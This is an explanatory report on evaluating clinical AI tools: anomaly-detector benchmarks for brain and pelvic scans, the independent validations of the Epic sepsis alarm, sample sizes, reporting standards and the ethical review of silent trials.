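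Brain-imaging researchers often take a related shortcut, drawing the healthy training images from the same collection as the diseased test images. Ten of the 33 studies did this. Eight of the ten used BraTS, a collection of scans from people with brain tumours, so their "healthy" images were slices that the tumour did not reach. Frotscher's group objects that such slices hardly represent a healthy brain. Because the training and test images share a source, these studies also don't test how the detector handles images from an unfamiliar hospital.

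External validation avoids both problems by testing the model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. The sepsis detector in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* was trained on American intensive care records. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 on held-out American patients to 0.67 on patients in Berlin. The neural network outperformed a simple statistical model in every comparison on the American data, but did worse in one of the Berlin comparisons. One possible reason is that the network's inputs included which tests staff had ordered, and ordering habits differ between hospitals.

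Testing a model on data from a new hospital can still overstate its performance if the tester leaves out hard cases. The Berlin researchers began with 60,332 intensive care stays and analysed 40,132. Among other exclusions, they dropped stays with less than six hours of data, stays with gaps of 12 hours or more, and patients whose sepsis began within four hours of admission. Each exclusion has good technical reasons, but a tool on a live ward would be used on all of these patients. The US rules for sepsis software require representative data, which would mean either including these patients in the data or excluding them from the tool's intended use.

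Test sets can also contain too much obvious disease. Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien (2025), in *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, note that many medical anomaly detectors have been built around large, bright lesions that are easy to see. When Kadhim and colleagues added artificial faults to pelvic scans, they left out three scans in which the fault was too faint. They also excluded white-matter damage from small-vessel disease, a whole category of brain abnormality, because the collection had no outlines for it. Both exclusions are reasonable in a research paper, but they probably removed hard cases.

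### Deciding who was ill

If a hospital investigates only the patients the tool flags, it will find no missed cases and the calculated sensitivity will be 100%. The reference standard has to cover unflagged patients too, or at least a random sample of them, and the people applying it should not know which patients the tool flagged.

The "normal" cases need checking as well. Frotscher's group treated scans from the general population as free of lesions without confirming it, and Mahé's group found that studies did not consistently report how they had screened their healthy volunteers. If 20 of 1,000 supposedly normal scans contain an unnoticed lesion, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag 18 of those 20 and about 29 of the other 980. The tester would record all 47 as false alarms, calculate a specificity of 95.3%, and count the two missed lesions as correct results.

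When unnoticed lesions are labelled as normal in the test data, the tool looks worse than it is. A strict anomaly detector trained on data with the same mistake may learn to treat such lesions as normal and miss them in patients.

The definition of sepsis can also differ between hospitals. The Berlin records had no bacterial culture results, so the researchers inferred a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. All 4,134 Berlin patients with sepsis therefore met that threshold, compared with 74% of the American patients with sepsis. Some of the fall from 0.84 to 0.67 may come from this difference in definition rather than from the model.

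### How many patients a test needs

For sensitivity, only patients with the condition count. The usual formula for the number needed is

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

where s is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90%, known to within 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 139 patients.

| Margin around 90% sensitivity | Patients with the condition | All patients, at 1% prevalence |
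|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 3,500 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 13,900 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 38,500 |

These totals would include enough ill patients on average, but a given sample could have too few. To be fairly sure of getting 139, a hospital would need to draw about 16,000 patients. Well patients are plentiful, and 13,761 of them would be enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within half a percentage point.

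A design that takes less work includes every patient with the condition over several years and a random sample of the rest. It gives sound estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the tester must calculate the positive predictive value using the hospital's real prevalence. Even this design fails for very rare diseases. Finding 139 examples of the heart block mentioned earlier, which appeared in fewer than 0.002% of tracings, would require about seven million tracings.

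A perfect score in a small test is only weak evidence of a low miss rate. A tool that misses 5% of cases still has a 4.6% chance (0.95 to the power of 60) of catching all 60 cases in a test. A test of 60 cases with no misses can therefore rule out miss rates much above 5%, but not a rate of 4%.

For models that predict risk, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend testing on at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. If sensitivity is 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 such patients and about 4 with 200. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advises against such rules of thumb because many validation studies are too small and the sample size should be calculated for the particular model and setting. *External validation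 of clinical prediction models* likewise found simulation more reliable than rules of thumb for setting the sample size.

Each subgroup needs enough patients for its own estimate. If half of the 139 patients are women, the margin of error for women is about 7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real difference between the sexes. Repeated data from the same patient add little precision. Kadhim's 242 artificial faults came from the scans of only 49 men, and the team rightly calculated its uncertainty by resampling patients, keeping each man's images together.

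### What counts as one case

A bedside tool may score a patient every hour. The tester has to decide whether to count patients, hours or scores at one fixed time, and this choice can make the same alarms look excellent or useless. In an invented example, the tool raises an alarm in one of the six hours before a patient develops sepsis, and in two of the 48 hours that another patient spends on the ward without sepsis.

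| Unit of counting | Patient who develops sepsis | Patient who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Caught | False alarm |
| Hour | 1 of 6 hours flagged (17%) | 46 of 48 hours correctly unflagged (96%) |
| One score, six hours before sepsis or at a matching time | Missed, unless the alarm came in that hour | Probably unflagged |

Length of stay can distort the results when patients are counted by their highest score, although this method seems to match practice, since one alarm is enough to bring a nurse. The longer the stay, the more opportunities there are for a high score to occur by chance. Patients without sepsis often have longer records, because theirs run until discharge while those of septic patients stop when sepsis begins. When the Berlin researchers cut the records of patients without sepsis to comparable lengths, the AUROC for highest scores rose by 0.08.

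Testing at one fixed time, such as six hours before onset, has a different flaw, because patients without sepsis have no onset to count back from. For these patients, some researchers use the last hours before discharge, when they are usually at their healthiest and easy to tell from someone about to become septic. Choosing a comparable time earlier in the stay lowered the AUROC on the American data by 0.14. A hospital also can't run a tool this way, because nobody on a ward knows when sepsis will begin.

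For a tool that scores patients continuously, hourly counting is closest to real use and also measures the alarm load. With the threshold set for 80% sensitivity, the sepsis model raised 0.25 alarms an hour per American patient without sepsis and 0.55 per Berlin patient without sepsis. Silencing the tool for four hours after each alarm cut these rates to 0.06 and 0.14. At the reduced Berlin rate, 18 patients without sepsis would still set off about 60 alarms a day. Patients with sepsis set off 0.18 alarms an hour each, only slightly more than those without.

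A hospital should ask for the model's sensitivity per patient and its number of false alarms per patient per day. The sensitivity figure should not count alarms that come more than a set time before the event.

Imaging has the same problem, because a tester can count patients, slices, lesions or voxels. None of Mahé's 33 studies counted lesions. A low Dice score might mean that the detector missed the lesion, or that it found the lesion but also marked a lot of healthy tissue. If it marks all 100 voxels of a lesion and 9,800 healthy ones, the score is 0.02.

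### The brain MRI benchmark

In December 2025, Frotscher's group published the largest test to date of strict anomaly detectors on brain scans. The paper's text describes six models, but its results cover eight. The group trained them on 2,976 T1 and 2,972 T2 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. T1 and T2 are MRI settings that make different tissues look bright. The group used 92 further scans to tune the models and set the thresholds, then tested the models on 2,221 T1 and 1,262 T2 scans. The test set included healthy people and patients with tumours, old strokes, multiple sclerosis or white-matter hyperintensities, which are small bright spots in the brain's connecting fibres.

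Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65, although a few entries in the detailed tables are lower. Disyre was the strongest detector overall, but none was best at everything. The table compares Disyre, which learns to repair artificial damage in healthy scans, with PatchCore, which measures the distance to a bank of normal features. All thresholds were fixed in advance.

| Test scans | Disyre | PatchCore |
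|---|---|---|
| Tumours, T2 | 0.645 | 0.372 |
| Tumours, T1 | 0.264 | 0.321 |
| Stroke, T1, scanners used in training | 0.432 | 0.148 |
| Stroke, T1, new scanners | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| Stroke, T1, unidentified scanners, mostly small lesions | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Multiple sclerosis, T2 | 0.172 | 0.015 |
| White-matter hyperintensities, T1 | 0.109 | 0.049 |

The group concludes that the detectors missed small and faint lesions more often. That is probably right, but an error of a few voxels lowers the Dice score more when the lesion is small. Among the stroke patients, every detector's scores fell steadily as the amount of damaged tissue decreased. The amount of damage affected performance more than the scanner did, though Disyre did markedly worse on new scanners when the damage was extensive.

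The results on healthy people matter most for anyone setting a threshold. With one fixed threshold, PatchCore wrongly marked 320 of every million voxels as abnormal in healthy people whose scans resembled the training data. In another healthy group, scanned on older 1.5-tesla machines that were scarce in the training data, it marked 18,400 per million, or 57 times as many. Disyre was steadier, with rates between 400 and 1,990 per million across the three healthy groups. A hospital that bought PatchCore based on the first group's results but used the older machines would get far more false alarms than it expected.

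Every detector falsely marked more of the brain in older people and in men. One detector marked 1.05% of voxels in healthy men's T1 scans and 0.60% in women's. The gap was smaller for the best detectors. The researchers suggest that separate thresholds by age and sex could even out the false alarms. However, a higher threshold for older people would also make detectors miss more disease in the age group that has most of it.

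More training data is unlikely to solve these problems. When the group trained on only 92 healthy scans, about 3% of the total, most of the detectors did almost as well on the 92 scans used for tuning as they did when trained on the full set.

The benchmark is a better test than most, but it makes the detectors look better than they should because the tuning scans came from the same disease collections as the test scans, so the thresholds suited that mixture of diseases and scanners. The paper's first author also developed the runner-up, ANDi, although the group invited the other methods' developers to check its versions of their software. The false alarm rates count voxels, so they do not measure how many healthy people would have set off an alarm.

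### Why the threshold has to be local

The radiotherapy study by Kadhim's group, which appeared in May 2026 and in a journal that October, similarly concludes that no universal threshold exists and that each site, scanner and task needs its own calibration. This conclusion rests more on experience than on measurement, since the pelvic scans came mainly from one scanner and the group built a separate model for brains. The brain benchmark provides stronger evidence for it.

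The pelvic detector had an AUROC of 0.97 for artificial faults and 0.95 for 36 real anomalies, such as metal hips and cropped images. The brain detector had an AUROC of 0.81, which may be optimistic because the team used the radiologist's outlines to pick the slice where each abnormality was largest, and nobody would know which slice to pick in ordinary use.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the pelvic detector's sensitivity was about 91% for both kinds of anomaly. The team took that result from the test data, which included only about 50 normal scans, so two or three scans determine where the 5% threshold falls. The detector also missed all five hydrogel spacers, gel implants that hold the rectum away from the radiation. Missing five of the 36 real anomalies would limit sensitivity to 86%, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 91%.

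A hospital that sets its own threshold needs two separate groups of local patients, one to set the threshold and another to test it. It can't rely on the maker's published sensitivity, because that figure was measured at a different threshold.

### Abnormalities the test set does not contain

A sepsis detector can be tested on a dataset with enough cases of sepsis. An anomaly detector in the strict sense is meant to catch anything unusual, and no dataset contains every kind of abnormality. Its overall sensitivity is an average over the abnormalities the tester included, so it depends on their proportions. Suppose a detector catches 95% of tumours and 40% of small lesions. Its overall sensitivity is 84% if tumours make up 80% of the test cases and small lesions the rest, but 51% if those proportions are reversed.

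Kadhim's brain test had 255 abnormalities in 21 categories. Twelve of those categories had fewer than ten examples, and five had only one. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next abnormality belongs to an unseen category by dividing the number of categories seen once by the total number of cases, here 5 ÷ 255, or about 2%. The true chance is probably higher, because the team had already removed one category and the label "nonspecific lesion" can cover many diseases.

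Testers can reduce this problem but can't remove it. The most useful step is to report sensitivity separately for each type and size of lesion, along with the number of cases. A tool that catches none of five cases, as happened with the spacers, could still have a true detection rate of up to 45%, so results from small groups can be a reason for concern but are not conclusive. Testers can also leave one type of lesion out when setting the threshold and then test on that type, which imitates meeting an unfamiliar disease. Artificial lesions can fill gaps in the data, but Mahé's group warns that they may make a detector look better than it would on real disease.

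If a detector has good results for tumours but not for infections, its maker can claim that it flags tumours, and can say that it may catch other problems but should not be relied on to do so.

### A local set of difficult cases

A random sample contains few of the rare emergencies that worry doctors most. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes a remedy that an ordinary hospital could carry out. The staff define the intended use, list the kinds of case the tool is likely to get wrong, work out how many of each they need, collect and label them, and run the tool on them. A radiologist reviews the errors for dangerous failures and repeated patterns.

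At a community hospital group in Ontario, the team tested a commercial tool that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The tool had learned from labelled examples of ten kinds of abnormality, so it was not strictly an anomaly detector, but its users would face much the same question about what it might miss. The team used 410 X-rays, of which 250 were recent and unselected and 160 were chosen for their difficulty.

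| | Maker's figure | 250 recent X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.9% | 75.2% |
| Specificity | 93.4% | 82.9% |

The model's sensitivity was only 50% to 52.5% on critical, unusual and solitary findings. Three other models, trained on public data, did similarly badly. All four missed an obvious pneumomediastinum (air trapped in the centre of the chest), which can mean the patient needs urgent surgery.

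The groups of difficult cases were small. With 20 unusual findings and a measured sensitivity of 50%, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, all far below the maker's figure of 95.9%. The team calculated that about 68 abnormal images are enough to show that the sensitivity of a tool expected to reach 95% exceeds 85%, and 19 are enough to show that it exceeds 70%.

The 410 images amounted to about 1% of the hospital group's yearly X-rays, and staff could have gathered more than 80% of them in six months. Staff found the difficult images by searching radiologists' reports, so the set can't include findings the radiologists missed. The difficult images must not be counted in the overall sensitivity, because they were chosen for being hard. A hospital that wants to reuse the set to test later versions of the model should not share it with the maker, who could train on it.

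### What the reporting standards ask for

A hospital reading someone else's test needs to know how the tester carried out each step, but papers often leave this out. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, lists threshold selection, missing data, subgroup results, uncertainty and the origin of the data among the usual omissions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many studies did not report enough numbers to reconstruct the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

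Reporting standards are checklists meant to prevent this. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) best fits a test of whether a detector finds disease. According to *AUDIT-AI*, it has 40 items, including 14 new ones for AI and four revised from older items.

| Standard | Suitable for | What the report must describe |
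|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Tools that detect a condition the patient has now | Intended use, place in the workflow, origin and labelling of the data, processing, external testing, fairness |
| TRIPOD+AI | Models that predict a condition or outcome | Data sources, patients, inputs to the model, performance |
| CLAIM | AI for medical images generally | Origin of the data, reference standard, design of the test |

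*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describe these uses in more detail. STARD-AI would apply to a brain-bleed detector, and TRIPOD+AI would apply to a model that predicts sepsis six hours ahead.

The reporting standards cover what a paper discloses and set no minimum performance, so a paper can satisfy every item and still describe a poor test. Judging the test itself requires a different tool. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* recommends using QUADAS-3 to assess bias in an accuracy study, and adding QUADAS-C when the study compares two products or a product with a clinician.

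The STARD-AI checklist has a column for the page where each item appears. A hospital can send a vendor the blank checklist and ask them to fill in that column.

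## What independent tests of the Epic sepsis alarm found

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outside researchers published what they called its first independent validation. Epic Systems, which sells patient-records software, released the model in 2018. This single-condition detector uses a patient's age, test results, medication and other data to calculate a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient records from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers used it, Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports.

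### Why the start of sepsis is hard to date

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. According to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, it affects about 1.7 million US adults a year, and its common signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, can resemble those of other conditions. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, but doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis until later.

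No single test shows when sepsis began, so researchers apply a rule to the patient's records afterwards. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Doctors rarely record when they first suspected an infection, so researchers infer the time from orders for antibiotics and for a culture, a laboratory test for bacteria. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated therefore doesn't count as a case.

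The rule used to define sepsis changes which patients are counted as having it and when it is judged to have begun. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three rules to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases, with a median onset 4.1 hours after arrival. The rule behind Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366 cases, with a median onset of 5.8 hours, and a public health surveillance rule gave 3,881 cases, with a median of 1.7 hours. Doctors' own judgement may also differ from these rules. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Sepsis-3 onset times differed from the times at which 153 clinicians would have started treatment.

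### The 2021 Michigan study

The first independent test covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the hospital's alarm threshold, a score of 6, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The positive predictive value follows from these counts:

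true alarms = 2,552 − 1,709 = 843

positive predictive value = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alarm for each patient. The absence of an alarm was little reassurance, since sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alarm, compared with 6.6% of all stays.

Most true alarms were for patients whom doctors were already treating. Only 183 of these 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so the alarm flagged 38 hospital stays for each patient whose treatment it might have brought forward.

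Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration and skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It said their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. It rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that hospital administrators can see the formula and its inputs.

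The choice of threshold does not explain the poor result. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the 67% missed here. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, because those are the people a sepsis alarm is meant to help, but helping them would have required staff to keep responding to alarms despite thousands of false ones.

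A 2023 study at five hospitals compared Epic's model with older rule-based scores, including SIRS, which counts simple signs such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate. TechTarget reports that Epic's model was more accurate at higher thresholds but missed more cases and was slower. Epic replied that the study's threshold was several points higher than most customers use, and that a lower one would give earlier alarms, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

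Epic objected to a low threshold in 2021 and a high one in 2023. Both objections are reasonable, but together they suggest that hospitals had to choose between too many false alarms and alarms that came too late.

### A label that followed the doctors

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from how Epic decided which patients had sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, describes two problems with Epic's method. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory tests.

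If a patient's organs begin to fail at 6 a.m. and a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, an alarm at 9 a.m. is three hours late, but Epic's label counts it as three hours early. The alarm therefore looks better when doctors are slower to treat. A patient whose sepsis no doctor recognises may never be counted, in which case missing that patient does not lower the model's measured performance.

Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made the problem worse. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders drugs and tests, those orders enter the record and raise the score, so the alarm alerts the doctor to a condition they already suspected.

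A second Michigan study measured how much the model depended on such clues. It covered about 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, and used scores the model had produced during their care (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
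| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The last result is barely better than guessing. Some of these patients may have shown no sign of sepsis before the culture, in which case no model could have found them. But hospitals buy early warning systems to detect sepsis during this period.

Singh thought Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and its timing, not that its analysis was wrong. A study by Cull and colleagues (2023) supports this explanation. Like Epic, it used diagnosis codes, and it found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, though its patients were also different.

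### The same alarms counted two ways

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the original version of the model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The model raised an alarm in 7,183 visits. They checked whether sepsis occurred within six hours of the alarm and, separately, whether it occurred at any time during the visit or hospital stay.

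| | Sepsis within six hours | Sepsis at any time |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 550 | 2,253 |
| False alarms | 6,633 | 4,930 |
| Missed cases | 3,180 | 3,180 |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The positive predictive value is four times as high in the second column, although the software did the same thing. A vendor could quote 31% and a critic 8%, and both would be reporting the paper accurately.

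Neither figure is a good guide to the alarm's usefulness. The second column counts alarms as successes even if they came after sepsis had begun, as half of the 2,253 did. The median warning time was 0 minutes. The first column counts 1,703 patients who had sepsis as not having it. Counting them as sepsis cases lowers sensitivity within six hours from 14.7% to 10%.

A fairer count would exclude only alarms that came after the onset of sepsis. About 1,127 of the 7,183 alarms, or 16%, came at or before onset. The paper's timing analysis places nearly all of these within six hours of onset, but its table lists only 550 in that window, so the true share of alarms in that window could be anywhere from about 8% to 16%.

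The model was far better than chance at identifying patients with sepsis. About 31% of its alarms were right, compared with the 3.7% expected from random alarms, since 3.7% of visits involved sepsis. Apart from the cases it missed, its main weakness in Houston was timing. Even these results may overstate its performance, because doctors could see the alarms. An alarm may have prompted them to order the culture and antibiotics that then made the patient count as a sepsis case.

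### Why the results differed between hospitals

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

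The link between a hospital's sepsis rate and the model's AUROC depends heavily on two of the nine hospitals. Sepsis occurred in about 12% of encounters at both, and the AUROC was only 0.54 at one and 0.56 at the other. At the other seven, sepsis rates ranged from 4.0% to 8.2% and AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.72. The correlation is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals but only −0.2 without those two.

The patients at a single hospital can also change over time. When COVID-19 arrived, the number of sepsis alarms jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

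*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covered 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, but only three concerned the sepsis model, and all three tested the original version. The main pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Nine of the eleven pooled results came from the nine hospitals in the case-mix study, and the other two came from Michigan. The pool does not include Cull's 0.83, which would have raised the average. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary too much for the average to be a good prediction for any particular hospital.

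Epic responded that the review mostly covered first-generation models. The company told TechTarget that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). Epic's description of the review is fair, but the older results still matter because more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version.

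### The newer version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of model, built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also replaced the billing-code label with Sepsis-3, which is an improvement. But Sepsis-3 still depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody recognises is still not labelled as sepsis in the training or test data.

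The validation Epic cited, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, each of which had adapted the model to its own patients. The researchers excluded scores produced after sepsis began and chose a threshold at each site that gave 60% sensitivity. Andrew Wong was also an author of the 2021 Michigan study.

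| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis began | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
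| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 is clearly better than the original, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, with positive predictive values of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. But at least three-quarters of the patients flagged by version 2 did not have sepsis. The thresholds varied so much that a hospital using Emory's threshold of 37 could miss far more cases than Emory did.

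The last row also changes how to read the 60% sensitivity. The model does not give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before a blood count was available. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Many were probably ill on arrival and had little to gain from a prediction, but a hospital should not expect the software to flag 60% of all patients with sepsis.

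Counting every score separately makes the workload look heavier. For each score above the threshold that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours, 20 to 34 others above it were not. The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so one patient can account for many of these scores, and a well-designed alarm system would not sound for each one.

Comparing these AUROCs with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement. The earlier study covered admitted patients, but the new one includes people who visited the emergency department and went home. Many of the people sent home were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis, which raises the AUROC.

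Dutta and colleagues measured this effect when they also tested version 2, which had been retrained on local records and ran silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUROC was 0.89 using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department.

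The AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 with the Medicare rule and 0.85 with the surveillance rule. At a threshold chosen with the Youden index, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and 11.4% of the flagged patients had sepsis. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%.

Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. In Wong and colleagues' study, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they used the earliest order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test as the cut-off. Doctors often measure lactate in the blood when they suspect sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, using only scores from before the first antibiotic or culture order made no difference for Sepsis-3, but using only those from before the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose, which suggests that sepsis was more common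 among the remaining patients and that they were harder to rank, so the fall may be due as much to the patients as to the model.

### What happens when staff silence repeat alarms

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of the model without local retraining. It ran silently at three Boston-area hospitals during 31,951 visits. When the evaluation used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alarms were correct. Comparing patients hour by hour lowered the AUROC to 0.62 and the share of correct alarms to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

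The hourly AUROC is much lower than the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found when counting individual scores over a 12-hour period. The lack of local retraining may explain some of the difference. The method may explain more, since Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and then averaged it. Most sepsis begins early in a visit, so when all hours are pooled, a model can raise its AUROC by giving new arrivals higher scores, but this doesn't help when it ranks patients at the same hour.

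Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alarms to reduce the workload. In the Boston data, silencing them for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53. If a patient set off a false alarm at 8 a.m. and developed sepsis at 3 p.m., the software would suppress a correct alarm at noon. This may be common, because patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alarms. A hospital that plans to silence repeat alarms should test the model with the silencing switched on, since the published sensitivity may not apply.

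### Whether patients did better

Accuracy studies cannot show whether the alarm saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model had improved outcomes, and that study looked at the original version. Cull's group compared patients treated before and after a hospital introduced the alarm and reported 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis.

That is a large effect, but a change in who receives the diagnosis could produce it. Suppose 100 patients are diagnosed with sepsis before the hospital introduces the alarm, and 20 of them die. Afterwards, staff look harder and also diagnose 60 patients with milder cases, all of whom would have survived anyway. There are still 20 deaths, but the odds of death fall from 20:80 to 20:140, a drop of 43%. The study is vulnerable to this error because it identified sepsis from billing codes. Counting deaths among all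 admitted patients, with or without a sepsis diagnosis, would avoid it.

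## Ethical review and the silent trial

The newer Epic model was run silently at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. In a silent trial, the tool processes patients' live data, but the clinicians treating them cannot see its output. This is the closest a hospital can get to real use without changing anyone's care. The tool still processes the records of thousands of patients, most of whom never hear about it, so the hospital must find out beforehand whether the study needs an ethics committee's approval.

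### Research or quality improvement

In the United States, whether a silent trial needs ethical review depends mainly on its purpose. The Common Rule governs federally funded research, and many hospitals apply it to all their research. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Work meant only to improve a hospital's own services is quality improvement, which generally does not need ethics committee review. The United Kingdom makes a similar distinction, and its Health Research Authority has an online tool to help staff tell research from service evaluation and clinical audit.

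Whether a study counts as research depends on its purpose, so two identical studies can be classified differently. Suppose two hospitals run the imaginary head-scan detector silently for three months. One wants to decide whether to buy it, and the other wants to learn whether such detectors work in emergency departments generally. Patients face the same risk at both, but only the second study is clearly research. An intention to publish doesn't by itself make a study research, since hospitals also publish quality improvement projects.

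Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, says that no clear line separates medical research from hospital operations or quality control, and that researchers and bioethicists often disagree about which is which (University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Patients aren't being told about the AI systems advising their care*). The distinction also discourages testing, because a hospital that switches on a purchased tool for every patient may need no ethical review, while one that tests the tool first may wait months for approval. Project teams have a reason to call their work operations or quality control to avoid the delay, so it is safer to send the ethics committee a short description and let it decide whether the project is research.

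Committees that do review silent trials differ in how they treat them. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent trials typically qualify for expedited review in the United States, so one or a few committee members can approve them without a full meeting. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report in *P-WIN deployment* that the board at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia classed a silent trial in intensive care as exempt and waived consent.

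### Permission and consent in three jurisdictions

Calling a study quality improvement does not take it outside device law, which has its own test for when a study needs approval.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Research under the Common Rule, and device studies under FDA rules | Clinical investigations of devices; national law covers other research | Most research involving patients |
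| Regulator's permission to study an unapproved device | Needed if the study poses a significant risk | Needed for class III software; lower classes can usually start once the country accepts the application as complete, unless an ethics committee refuses | In Great Britain, the maker notifies the MHRA, which has 60 days to object |
| Study without consent | A committee can waive consent for minimal-risk studies | Device law has exceptions, such as emergencies, but no general waiver for low-risk studies | In England and Wales, researchers can apply to use confidential records without consent |

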